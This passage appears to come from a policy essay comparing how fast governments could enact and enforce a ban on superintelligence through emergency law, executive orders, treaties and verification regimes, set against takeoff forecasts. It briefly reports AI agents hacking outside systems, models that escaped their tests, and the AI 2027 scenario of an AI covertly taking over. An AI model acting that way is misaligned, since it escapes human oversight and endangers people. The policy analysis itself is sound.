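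In all three cases the public could see the damage, most legislators accepted roughly the same remedy, and officials had a draft or a plan to start from. Time limits also helped, because legislators who doubt a measure can more easily vote for one that expires automatically. Many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers were due to expire after four years, the Treasury's authority to buy assets ended in 2010, and most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lasted two years.

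The well-known examples of emergency lawmaking are a selected sample, because they are famous for Parliament or Congress having acted. Congress's response to the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012 is cited much less often. The shooting was just as visible, but senators disagreed about the remedy, and a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate four months later. Congress didn't pass a major gun-safety law until June 2022.

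A legislature that agrees quickly on an emergency rescue can take much longer to agree on lasting restrictions. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation, 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Act's Volcker rule prohibits banks from most trading on their own account. Regulators didn't finish writing the detailed rule until December 2013, and banks didn't have to comply until July 2015, almost seven years after the bankruptcy. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the Volcker rule more than the bank rescue, because it would stop wealthy companies from doing something profitable and would need a technical definition of what it prohibited.

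AI could cross a threshold without any visible event. The evidence could be a rising curve in a confidential report, with no casualties and no consensus on what the curve means. A series of more noticeable incidents has provided a partial test of how Washington reacts. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked or probed outside systems. None of the incidents reported by mid-October appeared to have caused mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Congress had a draft law but no agreement on the remedy, and the main federal response was a voluntary pact.

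### Orders, export controls and injunctions

An executive branch can act within days if existing law gives it the power. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order arrived in the afternoon, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company had released them only three days earlier (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026).

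Its legal basis was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security, a legal website, says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic invoked a section on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

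Lawyers doubted that this would hold up in court. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export or a "release" under the regulations, since the letter targeted the models themselves and not any controlled information they had produced. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government had no formal tests or agreed thresholds for deciding that a model was too dangerous. But the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June after a review. They had lasted 18 days, which left the courts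 little time to decide whether they were legal.

The order is the best evidence so far of how fast the US government can act against a particular AI, but issuing it was easier than stopping superintelligence would be. Officials already knew the models existed because Anthropic had announced them. The order also restricted who could use the models but didn't limit what Anthropic could build. Under a similar order against an Automated Coder, a company would lose the help of its foreign staff, but its American staff could keep using the AI to develop a successor.

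An executive order is equally quick to sign, but it can impose only those duties on companies that an existing law allows. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report their largest training runs. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, in January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026 lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. The order's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, gives 2 June as the date of both proposal and enactment (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The process actually took longer. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's technological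 lead (Newsday, 2026).

The president could also declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block transactions within days. But the threat has to come largely from abroad, so the Act is poorly suited to an American company's data centre. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, about a year after Trump first used it to impose them.

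Courts can react sooner. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without statutory authority. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks and the Supreme Court after 55 days. A legally weak order against an AI company might therefore last only a few weeks, but that could be enough time for Congress to pass an emergency law if it acted as fast as it did on the bank rescue.

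The government can also seek injunctions. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, and one issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. But the government needs a law that the company has broken or is about to break. No federal law prohibits building superintelligence, so the government would currently need another ground, such as a danger to the public from a specific model.

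The EU already has something closer to a standing power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The power covers models on the European market, so it would be much less useful against a model that an American company used only for its own research.

### The White House Accord

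Voluntary commitments avoid the legislature and most of the legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing" and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no deadlines.

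The companies agreed the dates with the administration's AI task force more than two months later. The White House published them on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Commitment | Date | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
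| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | 124 |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | 124 |

Even if every company keeps to these dates, the Accord will take about four months to produce minimum standards that the companies set for themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. If an auditor hired on 31 December took 85 days, as METR did for its assessment of Anthropic, it would finish in late March 2027, almost six months after the signing. This is faster than any of the Western laws in the first table, but nobody can punish a company for missing a date, and none of the commitments requires a company to stop developing a model.

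The Accord's name could also make a ban harder to draft. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). A ban that used the administration's current meaning would prohibit spam filters, so Congress would have to write its own definition and defend it against the official one.

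### Response times compared

The next table shows how long each action took, counted both from the event that prompted it and from the formal proposal or decision. Each count ends when the action took effect, unless the table gives another end point.

| Kind of action | Example | From the event | From the proposal or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act | No single event | 12, 22 and 45 months |
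| Ordinary law after a crisis | Volcker rule, to the date banks had to comply | 82 months | 67 months |
| Emergency law | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | 37 days |
| Emergency law | US bank rescue, to the first payment | 43 days | 38 days |
| Emergency law | UK Coronavirus Act | 54 days | 6 days |
| Existing power | England's first lockdown rules | 55 days | 3 days |
| Existing power | Export order against Anthropic | 3 days | Same day |
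| Existing power | Grounding of US air traffic on 11 September 2001 | About 1 hour | Minutes |
| Voluntary pact | White House Accord, to the hiring of auditors | No single event | 93 days |

England's lockdown is the most instructive example in the table because ministers already had the power to impose it when the first COVID-19 case appeared, but took 55 days to use it. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March 2020, and ministers made it enforceable three days later under a 1984 public health law, without waiting for a vote in Parliament. The air traffic controllers who cleared US airspace on 11 September 2001 had not only the authority to act but also a simple instruction to give and no doubt that something was wrong.

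For AI, a law passed in advance could cut the legal part of the response from months to days. It would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, and name an official who can order a stop. That official would still have to decide that the law's threshold had been crossed, probably on disputed evidence and over the objections of a company worth a trillion dollars or more. If the law required proof of imminent harm, as Anthropic's draft does, that decision could take longer than all the steps that followed. Congress would also have to pass the law through the ordinary process, while the danger was still hypothetical.

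## How long international agreements take

A law passed in the United States or China couldn't stop companies in the other country from building superintelligence. A country that banned it alone would also face constant complaints that it was giving its rival the lead. Stopping development in both countries requires some kind of agreement between them, and treaties usually take years.

### From first talks to inspections

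A treaty starts with agenda-setting, the stage in which governments come to accept that there is something to negotiate. They then negotiate a text, sign it and ratify it, which means formally accepting its obligations. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The treaty enters into force when enough countries have ratified it. Reliable checks that other countries are complying can come even later.

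The table uses the official treaty records and calculates the months from exact dates. It leaves out agenda-setting, which rarely has a clear start.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force | First checks or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 months | 2 months | Each country's existing monitoring |
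| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34½ months | 20 months | First inspection agreement in force, February 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 months | 51½ months | Inspections, June 1997 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 months | 6 months | Inspections, July 1988 |
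| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9½ months | 15½ months | Freeze on the main chemicals, July 1989 |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not within a year of opening | 29 months | More than 12 months | None in that year |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the usual example of fast arms control, took effect 87 days after talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in ten days, but their countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft of a partial ban in 1962.

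Negotiators finished the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly partly because they dropped the hardest issue, which was underground testing. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The treaty therefore bans tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Work on superintelligence would probably be hard to detect from outside, like an underground test, because it happens inside buildings. France, which had first tested a nuclear bomb in 1960, and China, which was still developing one, never signed the treaty.

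The Chemical Weapons Convention was the slowest, largely because it covers private industry and has intrusive inspections. It could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification. Its preparatory commission spent the four years after signature hiring inspectors and writing procedures, so inspections began within weeks of entry into force. But Congress didn't pass the law applying the convention to American companies until October 1998, and inspectors didn't reach commercial chemical plants in the United States until 2000. An AI treaty would face the same delay in reaching companies, since they own the most important data centres.

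Negotiators took less than ten months to write the Montreal Protocol, but they had already agreed a framework convention in 1985. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, and it needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Its members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The change then applies to all members six months after they receive formal notice, without another ratification. If an AI treaty had the same rule, its members could lower a limit on computing within a year as software improved.

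The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it wouldn't help governments much in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. It excludes national defence and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, and an AI company would build a superintelligence during that kind of research. The convention also shows that rapid progress in a technology doesn't necessarily speed up treaty negotiations.

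### Resolutions, executive agreements and parallel promises

The UN Security Council can act much faster than treaty negotiators. A resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member state without ratification. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in 2006. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the September 2001 attacks, went further by imposing general rules on all countries. They had to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, and report within 90 days on what they had done.

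A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. The Council therefore can't impose a ban on the United States or China against its will. If both agreed to a ban, a resolution could quickly extend it to other countries, so that a company couldn't avoid it by moving its work to a data centre in the Gulf.

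Even if the United States voted in favour, the president would gain little new power at home. The 1945 law for carrying out the Council's sanctions mainly covers dealings between the United States and foreign countries or their nationals. It doesn't clearly cover an American company training an AI in Texas, so Congress would still need to act.

A binding resolution doesn't guarantee compliance either. North Korea has tested five more nuclear devices since 2006. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and the panel closed the next month. A permanent member can accept a ban and later end the monitoring, unless the original resolution sets no expiry date for the monitoring.

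The United States can make an executive agreement with another government, which the president can sign without the Senate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working 71 days later. Executive agreements suit things that governments do themselves, but the president can't use one to create a duty for private companies that no statute supports.

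Parallel commitments are faster still, because governments don't have to negotiate a text. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. But both leaders were promising to move weapons that their own armed forces controlled, and neither side had a right to inspect the other.

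An earlier case is closer to a pause in AI development. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to begin. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing and did so on 1 September. Parallel promises can start a pause quickly, but either side can secretly prepare to end it.

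Governments can combine bilateral agreements, treaties and Security Council resolutions. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, American and Russian negotiators took three days in September to agree a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, 41 days after the attack, though they later found evidence that Syria had kept some weapons. They could start so soon because the convention's inspectorate already existed and Syria had agreed under threat of American air strikes. Nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States or China.

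### Talks between the United States and China

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing were discussing the risks of AI but had not announced negotiations on limiting its development. Neither government's summary of Donald Trump's visit to Xi Jinping in Beijing in May explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Nine days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

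The two countries set the agenda quickly, but their agreement left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

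An AI company replacing its programmers with AI might not count as an incident, so a government could use the channel as agreed and never tell the other that human-level AI had arrived. It might also have good reason to keep quiet if it thought its own companies were ahead.

The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to find another term for it.

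Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump, after agreeing to the alert system in September, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

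Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but does not define the term.

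Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The tighter rules could make a later agreement easier to enforce by limiting how much computing power China has, but they could also convince Beijing that any American proposal for a ban is meant to keep China behind. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

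### Talks at the UN

The UN's process is slower and less ambitious. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. It scheduled the first full dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, 22 months after the compact was adopted, and the second for 2027 in New York.

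Neither the panel nor the dialogue has a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and both cover only non-military uses of AI. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on how verification could let outsiders confirm how a company trained an AI, what the AI can do and whether anyone properly tested it.

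### How long verification would take to set up

Neither country is likely to stop its companies for long if it can't tell whether the other is cheating. Two studies from July 2025 examine how each could check on the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, and still concludes that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technological advances.

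*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. To cheat, a country would have to get past all six. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined government.

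The lead times below are rough judgements based on these designs and on past inspections. They assume that both countries cooperate.

| Measure | Lead time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large data centres, with checks by satellite and of power use | Weeks | Agreeing what countries must declare |
| Inspecting known sites, interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers | 1 to 6 months | Hiring inspectors and protecting trade secrets |
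| Tapping networks, or re-running samples of a data centre's recorded work | 1 to 3 years | Building devices that both countries trust |
| Security features in new chips | 3 years or more | Designing the chips and replacing old ones |

Experience in Iraq supports the short end of the range for inspections. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear inspectors were at work there about six weeks later. When the Council demanded new inspections in November 2002, they began after 19 days. They began that quickly because the UN had already spent almost three years building up an inspectorate, whereas no such organisation exists for AI.

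The lead time also depends on what the agreement prohibits. If it requires companies to switch off their largest data centres, inspectors can check compliance with little more than a power meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre running language models that do research could look almost the same as one running customer-service chatbots, since both may run around the clock.

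New chips can't solve this problem quickly, even if manufacturers add the features to every one. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips would provide 84% of it after two years. The other 16% is all the computing power that existed at the start, which might have been enough to reach human-level AI. Inspectors would have to monitor those older chips some other way, or countries would have to destroy them.

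A first agreement would therefore probably have to start with a general shutdown of large training and research clusters and allow more activity as verification improved. This crude approach would be easier to check than a carefully drawn ban, but much more expensive for the companies.

### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill's "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" proposes a way to negotiate after AI crosses a threshold. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates the proposal to 26 January 2026. It is a work in progress that MacAskill doesn't currently plan to develop further.

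The trigger marks the start of the intelligence explosion. Governments would choose indicators in advance, such as AI benchmarks, investment and economic data, but a panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had reached that point. MacAskill wants the trigger to come before there is a serious risk of AI taking over or of one country becoming far more powerful than the rest. He also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see that an explosion may be close, and for AI to help with the negotiations.

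The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month, starting when the panel made its decision. During that month it would host a convention to draft several treaties on further AI development and on subjects such as new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though MacAskill expects the United States would still make the main decisions.

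He argues that a fixed event would turn a gradual change into a clear moment for action, and that the United States could pause for a month and still be ahead if its lead were considerably longer than that. Using an expert panel is a sensible way to avoid choosing one number as the trigger. But the panel would face the same conflicting evidence that left METR unsure in November whether Anthropic's models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold. One reader objected that the panel might announce an intelligence explosion that never came.

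One month is very short compared with the time it took to negotiate the treaties in the first table. Only the final test-ban talks were shorter, and they produced one narrow treaty after almost five years of preparation. MacAskill's analogy is the founding of the UN. Its members wrote the Charter at a 62-day conference in San Francisco, working from a draft the great powers had prepared the year before. The Charter became binding 120 days after it was signed, about six months after the conference opened.

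AI could speed up drafting and translation, and perhaps find compromises that people had missed, but the US Senate would still have to vote. Countries can reduce the wait by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries negotiated in 1947, applied provisionally for 47 years. But a government applying a treaty provisionally can still do only what its own laws allow, and the United States has no law that would let it impose the initial pause.

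MacAskill accepts that some time could pass between the threshold and the convention, and that the plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. To save time, governments could agree beforehand that the pause would begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold. He also expects much of the drafting to be done in advance, and says the pause could be extended if the delegates needed more time.

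The extension matters most because, if a one-month pause ended while senators were still considering the treaties, companies could resume work before any limit applied to them. The test ban took 87 days from the start of its final talks to entry into force, even with only three countries, a nearly finished draft and no inspections to organise. A pause tied to MacAskill's convention would need to last at least that long, and it would be safer to keep it in place until the treaties replacing it were in force.

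## Comparing the window with the time governments need

The table gives the total time a late ban would take, from detection to enforcement, for three kinds of response. Times are counted from the arrival of the Automated Coder. The first number in each range is for a government that does every step quickly, and the second is for a slow one.

| Months needed | Powers authorised in advance | Emergency national law | New treaty |
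|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the crossing | 2 to 11 | 2 to 11 | 2 to 11 |
| Deciding to act | ½ to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Enacting the measure | 0 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 25 |
| Enforcing it | ½ to 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Total | 3 to 14 | 5 to 25 | 7 to 48 |

The detection figures are the low and high estimates of the detection lag. The fast enactment times come from the USA PATRIOT Act and the final test-ban talks. The slow treaty time comes from the Montreal Protocol, which took 25 months from formal talks to entry into force and was still quicker than most treaties. The other numbers are rough judgements. The table applies only if the government eventually acts, and a deadlocked legislature might not.

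### The chance that superintelligence comes first

Under Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast, a government response that starts when the Automated Coder arrives would have about a 30% chance of coming too late if it took one year, and about a 60% chance if it took three.

In the next table, we interpolate for other response times by spreading the probability evenly over the first year and evenly over the logarithm of time after that. This puts Lifland's median at 25 months, close to the two years he gave in a later AXRP interview. Beyond three years, we use his 80th percentile of ten years from the same interview.

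The slower forecast is the AI Futures Project's model before Lifland adjusted it. The newest forecast, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is harder to use because it charts the time to superintelligence without stating percentages. Its main changes to takeoff speed work in opposite directions, so Lifland's December figures are still a reasonable guide. The faster column shortens all of Lifland's times by the same factor, giving a median of 18 months, which one of his colleagues expected in early 2026.

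| Response time | Faster forecast | Lifland, December 2025 | Slower forecast | Lifland, but starting at top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (advance powers, fast) | 10% | 8% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 months (emergency law, fast) | 17% | 13% | 11% | 33% |
| 7 months (treaty, fast) | 24% | 18% | 15% | 42% |
| 12 months | 39% | 30% | 26% | 57% |
| 14 months (advance powers, slow) | 43% | 34% | 28% | 61% |
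| 25 months (emergency law, slow) | 59% | 50% | 37% | 70% |
| 36 months | 65% | 60% | 43% | 76% |
| 48 months (treaty, slow) | 70% | 65% | 47% | 81% |

The last column is the least certain, because Lifland hasn't published a distribution for the time from top-expert AI to superintelligence. Its figures are based on the assumption that five eighths of the window has always passed when top-expert AI arrives, the same proportion as 1.25 years out of two. A 12-month response that starts at that point needs a window of at least 32 months, counted from the Automated Coder. The 57% would be 49% if half the window had passed by then, and 65% if three quarters had.

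The percentages for the shortest responses are probably too high, because training a leading model takes about three months and superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in the first few weeks. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A government that restricted AI research halfway through its response would have more time to finish.

### Which input matters most

For a government with powers already in place, the speed of detection matters most. On Lifland's forecast, a fast response comes too late 8% of the time if detecting the crossing takes two months, and 30% of the time if it takes 11 months. Taking two months to decide instead of two weeks raises the 8% only to 11%. For a treaty, the length of the negotiations matters most. If they take 25 months instead of three and everything else goes quickly, the chance of being too late rises from 18% to 54%.

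A response is also much more likely to be too late if governments wait for the later trigger. A 14-month response is too late 34% of the time if it starts at the Automated Coder and 61% if it starts at top-expert AI. Using the slower forecast instead of Lifland's only reduces the 34% to 28%. But both forecasts come from the same model, so the difference between them understates how much people disagree. Someone who shared the median view of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and applied it to the Automated Coder, would give even a two-year response about a 90% chance of being in time.

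### Three ways to get the comparison wrong

The window and the response time can be counted from different milestones without anyone noticing. Suppose an official reads that the window lasts two years and that a response takes 14 months, and concludes that there are ten months to spare. If the two years start at the Automated Coder but the law takes effect at top-expert AI, about 15 months have typically passed before the response begins, so it would end five months after superintelligence.

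Comparing medians is also misleading. Lifland's median window is 11 months longer than the 14-month response, but the response still finishes too late about a third of the time.

People also measure the government's response time only until a law passes, leaving out the time before it is enforced. In the slow emergency case, the legislature enacts the law after 19 months, when the chance that superintelligence has already arrived is about 42%. Enforcement begins six months later, when the chance is 50%. Six months may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it. The paper also criticises a proposed framework under which a federal body would have to evaluate models before release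 but couldn't block them. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could release the model without the evaluation.

### The case for stopping earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, wants governments to stop well before human-level AI. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so the limit should be low. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed.

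In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed that governments prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its measures include a ban on AI that improves other AI, which would stop the feedback loop before AI reached human level.

The strongest argument for these proposals is that they don't depend on the detection lag. Inspectors can count chips without knowing how capable an AI is, and a treaty that takes four years isn't too late if the negotiations start early enough. The obvious objection is that governments would have to give up useful AI because of a danger they haven't seen. A fixed limit on computation also gets weaker as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

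Some versions are less drastic. According to MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely wants the United States to ban training runs larger than those used for the models that escaped their tests in the summer. This would freeze AI near its current level instead of reversing several years of progress. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while most attention in the Senate was on a narrower bipartisan bill. Early action would avoid the timing problem, but only if a majority accepted it before there was clear evidence of danger.

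### The case for waiting

People who expect AI to progress gradually think governments will see the danger in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and plenty of opportunities to correct mistakes. Another argument is that AI's test scores have improved enormously while its effects outside the AI industry have been modest, so forecasters who expect a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why that gap would close. On this view, a restriction written now would probably address the wrong risks.

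*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions that can monitor advanced AI, and says democratic processes should determine the pace of progress.

This is a good approach if the window is long. Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs feel less pressing because people can do something about them later. But he gives slow takeoffs only a 40% chance, if "slow" means more than three years from the Automated Coder. The modest effects so far are also weak evidence about research inside AI companies, which can use a new model immediately.

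A dangerous AI might also give no visible warning. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and life seems fine for most people until AI takes over in 2030. Lifland explained that people have effectively lost control by the end of 2027, but the AI waits until it has built enough factories and power plants to do without humans. This is only a scenario, but it shows why the absence of a disaster wouldn't prove that governments still had time to act.

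The case for waiting is therefore much stronger if governments prepare while they wait. Christoph Winter, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which recommends preparing measures and activating them as the evidence develops.

### Making the window longer

Governments could also choose to slow AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but does not predict it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

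In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. In the late 2020s, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and manufacture them. They would then use sales records and electricity use to find existing chips, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

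The countries then set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in secure data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, so the slowdown need not mean giving up most of AI's benefits.

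The plan argues against waiting much longer than this, because the agreement could collapse and a secret programme could catch up. If a country's computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the missing 1.5% of its chips would provide as much computing power as the whole country had about four and a half years earlier. The project estimates that a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms might shorten that considerably.

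Some critics would therefore restrict research too. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controlling large data centres won't help if researchers publish an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to make spreading such discoveries a crime. One of the plan's authors was open to tougher restrictions if there was political support, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly use it.

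One reader of the announcement thought the plan relied on politicians adopting the AI safety community's view of China and superintelligence by 2028. The reader also asked why a government that believed the danger was so great would leave the technology with private companies instead of taking them over.

Another critic thinks the plan focuses too much on a race between the United States and China, when both governments may be more worried about AI's effects at home. The critic argues that a treaty would be sturdier if it built on domestic rules that already worked. The critic also thinks that handing so much control to AI by 2040 is too fast for most people to understand or consent to, and that the plan accepts the idea of a sudden takeoff too readily. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI had begun to speed up research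 sooner than most people expected.

The criticism about domestic rules is the most useful for judging a late ban. Plan A is a treaty that needs new equipment, so it would face the same delays as the treaties in the first table if governments waited for the Automated Coder. Domestic limits could start sooner and give governments more time to negotiate.

Other commenters would prefer a longer delay. One describes Plan S, an alternative in the scenario, as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Another would accept either Plan S or a version that mainly restricts the supply of chips. That version would slow algorithmic progress without trying to stop it, and might gain 15 to 30 years.

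### Powers that already exist

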